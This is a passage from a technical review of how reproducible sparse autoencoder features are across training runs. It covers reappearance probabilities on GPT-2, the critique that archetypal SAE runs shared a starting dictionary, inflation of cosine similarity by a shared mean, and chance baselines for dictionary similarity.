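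Averages and thresholds can also rank the same dictionaries differently. Suppose 60% of the features in one dictionary match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.10, while every feature in another matches at 0.68. The second has the higher average (0.68 against 0.61), but 60% of the features in the first pass a threshold of 0.7 and none in the second do. An L1 dictionary with many excellent matches and many dead features would resemble the first. The choice of measure could therefore help explain why L1 did so badly in Song and colleagues' data, but it can't be the main reason for the high TopK score, since most of their TopK pairs were far more similar than chance.

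Neither type is always more stable. TopK had the higher PW-MCC at the selected settings on two models, while L1 had more reproducible features in three other studies that used different measures and settings. The explanations based on dead features, sparsity and reconstruction are still conjectures. A direct test would be to train both types on the same activations at several matched levels of sparsity, with and without a loss that revives dead features. Researchers could then compare the average similarity and the share of features above a similarity threshold, for all features and for live ones, along with the reconstruction error. Until then, they have little reason to choose an SAE type for its stability without measuring it.

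### A proposal for routine reporting

Song and colleagues propose that researchers report a consistency score such as PW-MCC alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and that the field develop standard benchmarks for it. They argue that stable features would let researchers replicate each other's findings and reuse explanations instead of writing new ones after every training run. A score would also help readers judge an SAE they can't retrain because its training data is private. They accept that features from a single run can be useful for exploration, but they want stronger evidence of stability for claims about causes or safety.

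They found that two or three runs were enough for a steady estimate of the average. Besides training the autoencoders, they had to compare them using the Hungarian algorithm, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. The Gemma dictionaries were four times as large as the Pythia ones, so each comparison took about 64 times as much computation, which is one reason they used only two seeds for Gemma.

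Song and colleagues also warn that consistent features can be wrong or incomplete, and that the score may favour common patterns over rare but important ones. Features for minority groups, languages with little training data or infrequent behaviours may vary more between runs. Researchers might dismiss them for that reason, even though an auditor may be looking for infrequent behaviours.

They therefore report consistency by activation frequency as well as overall. The overall score is not enough because rare features barely affect it. In the Pythia results, the average would have dropped by only 0.004 if the similarity of the 127 rarest features had been zero instead of 0.51.

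## Ninety-six sparse autoencoders on GPT-2

A score such as PW-MCC describes a whole dictionary, but anyone relying on a single feature needs to know whether that feature would reappear in another SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, picked one, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each of its features.

The main experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, on the residual stream at layer 7. Each SAE trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights.

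### Reappearance probability

The reappearance probability of feature i is the chance that a newly trained SAE contains at least one feature whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with it:

pᵢ = P(max over j of cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7)

If Xᵢ of the N other SAEs contain such a match, the estimate is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

With independent seeds, Xᵢ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability pᵢ. This makes it possible to calculate how precise the estimate is. A feature with probability p is absent from all N reruns with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest probability that is still compatible, at the 95% level, with never seeing the feature again:

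p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The same reasoning gives a lower bound for a feature that returns every time.

| Reruns | Upper bound if the feature never returns | Lower bound if it always returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 95 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A feature that Paulo and Belrose found in none of eight other SAEs could therefore still reappear in almost a third of new runs. Most of the results in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* come from three seeds, so each feature has only two comparisons. These are enough to estimate what share of a dictionary's features are stable, but they give little information about any single feature.

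These bounds cover only the randomness of the starting weights. With a different data order or text collection, the same feature might have a lower probability. The neighbour-crowding study also kept the data order fixed, and it says this probably made its dictionaries easier to match.

### Stable, unstable and in between

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 reruns, a stable feature has a match in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most four. About 52% of the features were stable and about 10% unstable.

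The average probability was about 0.75, so a typical pair of these SAEs would share about three quarters of their features. This is far more than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the matching rule here is looser, because it ignores the encoder and lets two features in one SAE match the same feature in the other. The model and dictionary size also differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a distribution with many features at the top, a smaller group at the bottom and relatively few in the middle. Even so, 38% of the features lie between the two cutoffs. Given the overall average, the average for these features must be about 0.6. Comparisons between stable and unstable features exclude them.

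The shares also vary between experiments. A table covering several models and layers gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what appears to be the same GPT-2 setting. The number of seeds may explain some of the difference, since a related comparison of GPT-2's layers used only 21 SAEs per layer.

In that table, the unstable share for dictionaries of 16,384 features ranges from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Larger dictionaries were not always less stable. Increasing the size to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A jump that large may come from a training problem such as dead features, but that is a guess.

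### SAE types and longer training

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several SAE types on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. They report explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
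| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
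| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several sparsity levels at once. TopK and BatchTopK give almost identical results here, so it seems to make little difference whether the limit on active features applies to each token or to a whole batch.

Gerasimov and colleagues see the L1 SAE's greater stability and worse reconstruction as a tradeoff. Their table also allows a comparison at nearly equal reconstruction, which is missing from most of the dispute over TopK and L1. The L1 SAE has an explained variance of 0.856 with 91 active features per token, and the TopK SAE has 0.862 with 32. The L1 SAE still has more stable features and far fewer unstable ones, so poor reconstruction can't fully explain its stability on GPT-2, although it uses almost three times as many active features per token.

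JumpReLU weakens the case for a strict tradeoff. With 93 active features, it reconstructs as well as TopK does with 80, but has about a third as many unstable features. The ranking of the types also stayed the same when the researchers used similarity thresholds other than 0.7.

More training did not remove the unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, or some 1,300 features. Training on ten times as many tokens as in the main experiment lowered it by only about two percentage points. The stable share kept rising, but ever more slowly. The plateau makes undertraining an unlikely explanation for the remaining unstable features. It does not rule out poor optimization, because every run used the same training method and could have got stuck in a different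 local optimum.

### What unstable features respond to

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B explain the features, and its explanations of unstable features often mentioned letters, capitals or punctuation. One unstable feature responded to words that begin with "wr", and another to words that begin with "Rum" or "mist". The stable features included one for "no longer" and similar negations, and one for "so as to" and other expressions of purpose.

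Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. The explanations differed enough for GPT-5 to sort 100 of them into the two groups with 88% accuracy, given 50 labelled examples from each group but not the meaning of the labels.

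Stable features also had more accurate explanations. Perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among them as among unstable features. But, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, many unstable features had good explanations. The keyword comparison included only features that scored above 0.7, and 1,020 of these were unstable. If the researchers scored the whole dictionary, almost two thirds of the unstable features scored above 0.7, compared with about three quarters of the stable ones.

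Features for word beginnings can probably vary more between training runs than a feature for a fixed phrase. One run can give "wr" its own feature while another combines it with other rare beginnings, with little difference in reconstruction error.

### What happens when the features are removed

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the two groups matter by setting the coefficients of chosen features to zero (masking). They measured the drop in explained variance, then put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

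Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, so masking equal numbers of each would make the unstable ones look unimportant for that reason alone. The researchers therefore masked four unstable features for every stable one, choosing the features at random and repeating each test ten times. Stable features are active only about 2.4 times as often, so masking four unstable features removes about 1.6 times as many activations as masking one stable feature. Part of this surplus compensates for the weaker activations of unstable features.

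Despite this correction, masking unstable features changed the explained variance only slightly and the prediction loss modestly. Masking far fewer stable features did much more damage. The difference remained when the researchers rescaled each altered reconstruction to its original length, so it did not arise merely because masking shortens the vector.

The dictionary has only about 1,600 unstable features, so a test with 400 stable features would already mask almost all of them. Few unstable features would then remain to make up for the ones removed, so redundancy within the group could not hide much. However, the test measures average effects on ordinary text, so a feature that matters only on rare inputs would barely register, which is a problem for audits.

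Because unstable features contribute so little to reconstruction, Gerasimov and colleagues also tried a loss that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. This reduced the share of unstable features but made ordinary reconstruction substantially worse.

### Different axes in the same region

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one run's way of describing something that every run finds. Suppose part of the activation varies freely within a plane. One run learns the directions east and north, and another learns north-east and north-west. The first run describes the point one step east and three steps north as

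1 × east + 3 × north

and the second describes it as roughly

2.83 × north-east + 1.41 × north-west

Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so neither the reconstruction error nor the limit on active features favours one over the other. The directions differ, but both pairs span the same plane.

In this example, every direction has a cosine of 0.71 with its closest match in the other run, which just passes the threshold. The disagreement can be larger in more dimensions. A direction equally far from three perpendicular axes has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them, and with 100 axes the cosine is 0.1.

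Individual unstable features rarely return in another run, but as a group they occupy much the same region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues took all the unstable features of one run and found the few directions that best summarize them. These directions captured nearly as much of another run's unstable features as that run's own best directions did. A simple classifier trained on one SAE to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions worked almost as well on another.

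This region is smaller than the one that stable features occupy. The researchers measured its size with the effective rank. If σₖ are the singular values of a set of directions, which describe how far the set extends along each perpendicular axis, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ qₖ log qₖ), where qₖ = σₖ / Σσ

The effective rank is r if the directions extend equally along r axes and not at all along others. For sets with equal numbers of features, it was about 500 for unstable features (65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions) and about 620 for stable ones (81%).

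Agreement on a region of 500 dimensions is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane, because even a random subspace of that size would contain about 65% of the squared length of any direction, on average. The agreement is therefore most informative for the first few directions. All 96 SAEs also learned from the same activations, so the shared region may partly reflect the overall shape of those activations rather than any particular group of concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues mention one such possibility, since the outputs of transformer attention layers are known to concentrate in fewer dimensions than are available.

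### The synthetic test

Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 true features in 32 dimensions to check whether a shared subspace can produce unstable features. Eighty were ordinary directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly from every seed. For the 20 features in the plane, the reappearance probability was only about 0.25, and the learned directions matched the true ones poorly.

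The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues used does not apply in this case. With eight active features, it requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent, but any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

The test shows that features in a low-dimensional subspace can be unstable while the others remain stable. If the runs had differed only in their axes within the plane, with 20 features spread around it in each run, almost every feature would have had a neighbour in the other run well within 45 degrees and would have counted as returning. A probability of 0.25 suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane. In line with this, the researchers describe the overlap between the learned subspaces as clearly above chance, not as complete.

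The researchers could still partly recover the 20 true features from the data. They took activations where only one unstable feature was active, subtracted the rest of the reconstruction, and clustered what remained. They had to know the number of features in advance, and retraining the encoder with the recovered directions did not improve the reconstruction, so they present the procedure as a diagnostic, not a training method.

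Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises the same way. Nobody knows GPT-2's true features, so they could not check whether its unstable features come from low-dimensional groups, as they could with the artificial data.

### Evidence from other models

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied SAEs on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, and found no sign of a shared subspace. Five features had poor matches in other seeds but agreed with known biology. Four were active where proteins bind zinc. The fifth was active on a histidine, an amino acid, in a short sequence typical of certain enzymes. It was active on nine of the 23 copies of that sequence in the data and nowhere else in the proteins that contained it.

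For each of these features, Jedryszek and Crook took up to eight features from each seed with the most similar activity and compared the subspaces that the groups spanned. The average overlap was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for features for single amino acids and 0.23 for features that failed an interpretability test. The sample is small, and the SAEs were unusual, with 256 of only 2,048 features active at a time. But the result shows that an unstable feature can track something real even without a detectable shared subspace around it.

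*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary tended to be more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should allow many choices of axes. A feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours predicted stability better than any of the other five statistics they tried. A classifier that used all six statistics from a single run ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

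Crowded features might pass the threshold only because some unrelated direction is always nearby. To check this, the researchers compared when features were active. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next most similar feature. This is good evidence that stable features do reappear. It doesn't test Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation of unstable features, because the comparison included only stable ones.

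### Curved concepts

A related explanation involves concepts whose values form a curve or surface. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the days of the week form a loop in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and that colours, years and temperatures also form smooth shapes. When they moved an activation from the centre of "Wednesday" towards the centre of "Thursday", the model's predictions changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

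An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. A small group of features can span the subspace that contains it, with the whole group active at every point, or each feature can cover one stretch of the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. The SAEs they trained mixed the two approaches and used more features than necessary for each shape.

Tiling would make features depend on the seed. One run could centre its features on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and another on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. Both would cover the week, but few features would match. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that much of the reported instability may come from runs finding different but equally valid descriptions. Their main experiments compare SAE types and sparsity levels rather than seeds, so this is still a proposed explanation.

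Features that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve are seldom active together and need not point in similar directions, which affects how researchers should look for shared groups. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity failed to group the features for days, colours and temperatures, while statistics on which features are active together or exclude each other worked better. Jedryszek and Crook grouped features by the strength of their correlation. This method could miss a curve split among several rare features, because two rare features that are never active together have a correlation only slightly below zero.

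Researchers can also train a model to learn groups of directions from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes this approach for vision models, where the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. If language models are similar, the 500-dimensional region in GPT-2 may contain many small groups. Finding the same large region in every run would not show that the runs also found any of the same small groups.

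### A GPT-2 with random weights

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the autoencoder training on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. They call this the dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging demonstration in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs.

The share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable features outnumbered stable ones across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Explanation scores did not reflect this drop, as Heap and colleagues had already found for Pythia models.

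The contrast shows that the stability on the trained GPT-2 does not come merely from the SAE architecture or the matching rule, because both were the same for the random network. In their conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues also recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The control supports using it as a null check, at least for a whole dictionary. The case for filtering single features is weaker, since such a filter would have discarded the zinc features in Boltz-1.

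### Building a dictionary from many runs

If the same features keep returning, researchers can collect them. Gerasimov and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Go through the features of all the source SAEs in order, and add each one to a pool unless its cosine with a feature already there is at least 0.7.
2. Estimate the reappearance probability of every feature in the pool from the source SAEs.
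3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest probabilities.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The SAE built from the most probable features reached nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least probable features did worse than one trained from random weights for just as long. On standard benchmarks, the SAE built from the most probable features was slightly better at detecting concepts (0.673 against 0.656) and had better explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests that remove information by ablating features.

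The researchers conclude that stability need not reduce reconstruction quality, though only for dictionaries built from several runs. The brief training also made some features less stable than they had been in the pool. Since that training optimizes only for reconstruction, the less stable directions evidently improve reconstruction and are not just random.

The source SAEs determine both which features enter the new dictionary and how stable those features appear. This makes the stability estimates somewhat optimistic, especially with few sources. A stricter test would build two dictionaries from separate sets of SAEs and compare them.

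The procedure resembles Icasso, which also pools the results of many runs and merges near-duplicates. Himberg and Hyvärinen expected the Icasso approach to suit other algorithms too, but its similarity matrix would be far too large with 96 dictionaries. The procedure avoids building this matrix by comparing each feature only with those already in the pool.

With this shortcut, the pool could depend somewhat on the order of the SAEs. Icasso represents each cluster by its most central member, while Gerasimov and colleagues keep whichever version comes first, even if it lies at the edge of its group. The threshold can also merge features that are related but distinct. The reappearance probability corresponds to the size of an Icasso cluster, not to its quality index, because it measures how many runs contain a match but not how close the matches are once they pass the threshold.

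In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) used a simpler method that keeps every feature. They averaged the reconstructions of eight SAEs with different starting weights, which is equivalent to joining their dictionaries and dividing every coefficient by eight. On Pythia-160M, the features of the joint dictionary had an average similarity of 0.73 to their closest match in any of four repetitions, compared with 0.20 for a single SAE with the same total number of features. The single SAE reconstructed Pythia-160M's activations better, but on Gemma 2 2B the joint dictionary was better on both similarity and reconstruction.

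Gadgil and colleagues ablated the 20 features most closely related to gender to stop a classifier from using gender to predict a person's profession. The joint dictionary did worse than the single large SAE for all four pairs of professions they tested. The researchers suspect that its duplicates included more than 20 similar gender features, so some survived the ablation.

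## A claimed remedy and the controls a stability score needs

Pooling features from dozens of training runs takes a lot of compute, so a method that made a single run reliable would be useful. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed one in which every feature must be a weighted average of real activations. On the vision model DINOv2, they reported an average similarity of 0.927 between runs, compared with 0.542 for TopK. In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung pointed out that the archetypal runs had all started from the same dictionary, so the similarity between them was already perfect before training began.

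### Features made from activations

An ordinary SAE can point a feature in any direction. The archetypal SAE allows only

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are activations from the training data, and training adjusts the weights wᵢⱼ instead of the direction itself. With only two activations, (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the feature (3, 1), and every other allowed feature lies on the line between the two points. With more activations, the allowed features fill the convex hull of the data, the region enclosed by the outermost points. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. Fel and colleagues expected the constraint to help because an unconstrained direction can drift to a region without data, and runs with different starting points may drift to different places.

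DINOv2 produces over 250 million activations in one pass through the training images, far too many for every feature to have a weight on each. The researchers therefore used k-means, which divides the activations into groups and replaces each group with its average, called a centroid. They kept 32,000 centroids cⱼ. Centroids lie inside the cloud of data, so features made from them can't reach its edges. To compensate, the relaxed version adds a small free vector rᵢ to each feature:

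dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ + rᵢ, with ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ δ

The limit δ determines how far a feature may leave the hull of the centroids.

The main comparison used dictionaries of 2,000 features on DINOv2. Stability here is the same quantity as PW-MCC.

| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 |
| ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty | 0.839 | 0.710 |
| Convex NMF, an older method that also averages data points | 0.555 | 0.933 |
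| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE seemed to combine the stability of the older method with the reconstruction of a modern SAE. In the table, L1 is also more stable than TopK, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite on language models using the same measure. The choice of measure therefore can't fully explain the dispute about TopK and L1.

Fel and colleagues support their method with a bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries, D and D′, learned from datasets A and A′ that differ by at most ε:

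‖D − D′‖ ≤ √m ε + 2√m · min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

Here m is the number of features, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the data points' squared lengths. If the datasets are identical, ε is zero but the second term remains, and it is very large because ‖A‖ grows with the number of data points. Two dictionaries inside the same hull can be at most 2√m times the length of the longest data point apart, so the bound would hold even for runs that had nothing in common, and it gives no reason to expect two runs to agree.

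### Identical dictionaries before training

In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, each feature starts with a weight of 1 on one centroid, zero on all the others, and a free vector of zero, so feature 1 starts as centroid 1, feature 2 as centroid 2, and so on. If two runs use the same centroids, their dictionaries are identical before the first training step. The runs still differ in their encoders' starting weights and in the order of the data, but the stability score compares only the decoders. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison didn't have this advantage because their decoders started from different random directions.

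Brzozowski and Chung compared four conditions to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. They used the example notebook Fel and colleagues released, which trains on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean more agreement.

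| Condition | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal with the constraint switched off, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

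The last two rows match exactly because they are two implementations of the same SAE. Without the constraint, an archetypal SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE whose features start at the centroids. The table therefore has three distinct conditions, and the identical rows mainly confirm that the code works as intended.

An ordinary TopK SAE was more stable than the archetypal one when it started from the same dictionary. The convex hull constraint reduced agreement on both models and worsened reconstruction, especially on Pythia. This is strong evidence that the shared starting dictionary, not the constraint, produced the reported stability. However, the evidence is narrow because Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of images and one layer of a language model.

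As of early December 2026, Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The criticism largely does not affect their other results. In one test, they made collages of four objects and checked whether single features could detect each object. The relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94.5% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81.4% for TopK. Brzozowski and Chung say the method may have benefits beyond stability. The collage test did not separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point either, so it would be useful to add an ordinary SAE that starts from the centroids.

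### Agreement at the end and convergence during training

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where they start apart and move closer together. Only stabilization is evidence that the data and training objective favour particular features. For example, if Himberg and Hyvärinen had restarted ICA from the same point 15 times, every component would have looked reliable.

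The simplest way to tell the two apart is to measure the distance between runs throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung did this on Pythia-160M with dictionaries of 4,096 features, using nearest-neighbour matching to save computation.

- Two archetypal runs with the shared start had a distance of about zero from beginning to end.
- Two archetypal runs with random starts began at about 0.88 and reached about 0.35 after 50 million tokens.
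- Two ordinary TopK runs with random starts also began far apart and reached about 0.17.

The archetypal SAE stabilizes, but more slowly than the ordinary one. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that the constraint impedes convergence. They may be right, but the experiment may have disadvantaged the archetypal SAE in two ways. It had only 4,096 centroids to combine, while Fel and colleagues used 32,000. Its random initial weights may also have been a poor starting point, because a feature that begins as a mixture of many centroids starts near the middle of the hull. It is safer to conclude only that nobody has shown that the constraint helps different runs converge.

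The two experiments also gave different results for how much of the shared start remains after training. The archetypal distance on Pythia was 0.170 in the table but about zero in the training curve. The experiments used different texts, training lengths and matching rules, and any of these could have contributed to the difference.

A fixed starting dictionary can still be useful because it lets a second laboratory with the same data obtain nearly the same features, much as publishing the seed would. Explanations written for one dictionary would then mostly fit the other. But the runs agree because they share a starting dictionary. A different reasonable starting dictionary might have led to different features with equally good reconstruction, and comparing runs that share one can't reveal this. The same concern applies to the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all used one seed.

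Repeating k-means on separate samples of the data would be a fairer test of the archetypal SAE, because the starting dictionaries would then vary with the data. Fel and colleagues report a similar trend after changing 5% or 10% of the dataset, but that result is relevant here only if they also recomputed the centroids.

When runs begin from different starting points, their agreement can be informative. *Beyond SAEs* describes 16 kinds of synthetic data with known features. Across seven training methods, the similarity between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with their similarity to the true dictionary. This supports using agreement as a sign of success, at least for data that are sums of a few directions. Giving runs the same starting point would break this relationship, because it raises agreement without bringing the learned features closer to the true ones. *Beyond SAEs* also notes that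 earlier claims of improved consistency, including the one for the archetypal SAE, came from experiments with different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures. It compares its own method with six kinds of SAE under matched settings, but does not include the archetypal SAE.

### How a shared mean inflates similarity

Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem, this one with cosine similarity itself. Activations often have a large mean μ, so the data lie to one side of the origin. All the points are then in roughly the same direction from the origin, even if they are far apart.

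Suppose two features both contain μ, which has length 3, plus a part of their own with length 4 at right angles to it. Each feature then has length 5. If their own parts are unrelated, and so at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity is

(3 × 3 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.36

The features share only the average of the data, μ, but their similarity is 0.36. The shared average also makes a threshold easier to pass, because two features with the same μ component reach a similarity of 0.7 when their remaining parts have a similarity of only 0.53. Subtracting μ reduces the similarity to 0 for the unrelated features and to 0.53 for the related ones.

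These invented numbers are close to the real ones. The average similarity between two k-means centroids for layer 6 of Pythia-160M was 0.362 before centring (subtracting the mean activation) and 0.002 afterwards. For DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

The inflation differs between methods. An ordinary SAE has a decoder offset that can absorb the mean activation, so its features need not contain the mean. An archetypal SAE builds its features from data points, so all of them contain it. Comparing the two on uncentred activations therefore favours the archetypal SAE, even if both kinds are equally reproducible.

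Fel and colleagues write that they standardized their activations, which would have removed the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying library. The notebook may not be the exact code behind the published results, so it is unclear how much the mean contributed to the 0.927. The stable ranks that Fel and colleagues report are a warning sign. Stable rank is the total squared length of a dictionary's features divided by the part that lies along their strongest common direction. It was 142 for TopK but 5.9 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, so a single direction accounted for about 17% of the squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. A shared mean would produce this pattern, although Fel and colleagues interpret it as useful structure.

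Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in both experiments, so the inflation does not explain their results. Centring removes only the shared offset, and runs that start from the same dictionary still agree afterwards. Preprocessing also affected reliability in EEG, where subtracting a different average made ICA work better and brought back components that had seemed unreliable. Centring the activations mostly corrects the measurement instead.

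### What random dictionaries score

Even unrelated dictionaries have a similarity above zero, because each feature is compared with its best match among thousands of candidates. A short calculation gives the expected size of this effect.

1. Take a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions. The squared cosines between the random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has an average of 0 and a typical size of 1/√d. For large d, it follows a bell curve closely.
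2. The probability that a bell-curve variable is more than t standard deviations above its average is roughly e^(−t²/2).
3. Among F random candidates, the best match should be near the value that only one candidate is expected to exceed. Setting F · e^(−t²/2) = 1 gives t = √(2 ln F).
4. One standard deviation is 1/√d, so the best match is approximately

√(2 ln F / d)

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this is √(19.4 / 768), or about 0.16. The estimate is slightly high because step 2 overstates the probability, and a more exact calculation gives 0.14. A dictionary eight times as large would raise the 0.16 only to about 0.18, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of features. The dimension matters more, and with 131,072 features in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the formula gives 0.08.

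Brzozowski and Chung's curves allow a rough comparison with chance. For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, the more exact calculation gives a chance similarity of 0.13, or a distance of 0.87. The archetypal runs with random starts began at a distance of about 0.88, so they were initially no more similar than chance.

Liu derived a more precise version of this baseline, which came within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu reports scores as multiples of chance. In the small arithmetic network, the final similarity of 0.73 was 2.44 times chance. In Pythia-410M, the scores for dictionaries of different sizes all ended between 4.3 and 4.7 times chance after enough training.

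Multiples of chance can mislead when models have different dimensions. Similarity can't exceed 1, so the arithmetic network, where chance is 0.30, can't score more than about 3.3 times chance. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, where chance is about 0.12 for 10,000 features, so a score of 4.5 times chance is a similarity of only about 0.54. The language model therefore has the higher multiple but the less similar dictionaries. Reporting the score and its baseline separately avoids this confusion.

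A random baseline matters most when reconstruction looks good. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper (also published as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*), compares every stability score with the score random dictionaries get on the same measure. In training runs with little computation, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of chance, and longer training raised that similarity.

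*Beyond SAEs* reports a similar failure in synthetic tests. A TopK SAE with 12,288 features in 768 dimensions explained 40% of the variance, but its features had an average similarity of 0.18 to the true ones, compared with about 0.14 expected for random directions.

High similarity early in training can also be misleading. Liu found that restarting dead features during training raised similarity to 0.888 at the tenth pass through the data, but similarity then fell below that of runs without restarts. Measuring only at the tenth pass would have made restarts appear to fix instability.

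Scoring above this baseline shows only that the features are not random directions spread evenly over all dimensions. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes chance matches closer. If the features effectively occupied 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the formula would give 0.20 instead of 0.16. A stricter baseline would draw random directions with the same spread as the activations, or use all the unmatched pairs from two trained dictionaries, as Groppe and colleagues did for EEG. None of these baselines can show whether two runs started from the same dictionary. Two ordinary TopK runs on DINOv2 that began at the same centroids had a similarity of 0.93, which is far above chance but is not evidence that runs with separate starting points would converge.

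### Thirty-six pairs from nine runs

Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs form 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations because each SAE belongs to eight of them. If one run trains badly, it degrades all eight of its comparisons.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let the similarity of runs i and j be

sᵢⱼ = s + bᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where s is the overall average, bᵢ is the amount by which run i raises or lowers all its comparisons, and eᵢⱼ is variation specific to the pair. If b has variance B and e has variance E, the average over all pairs of R runs has variance

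4B/R + 2E/(R(R − 1))

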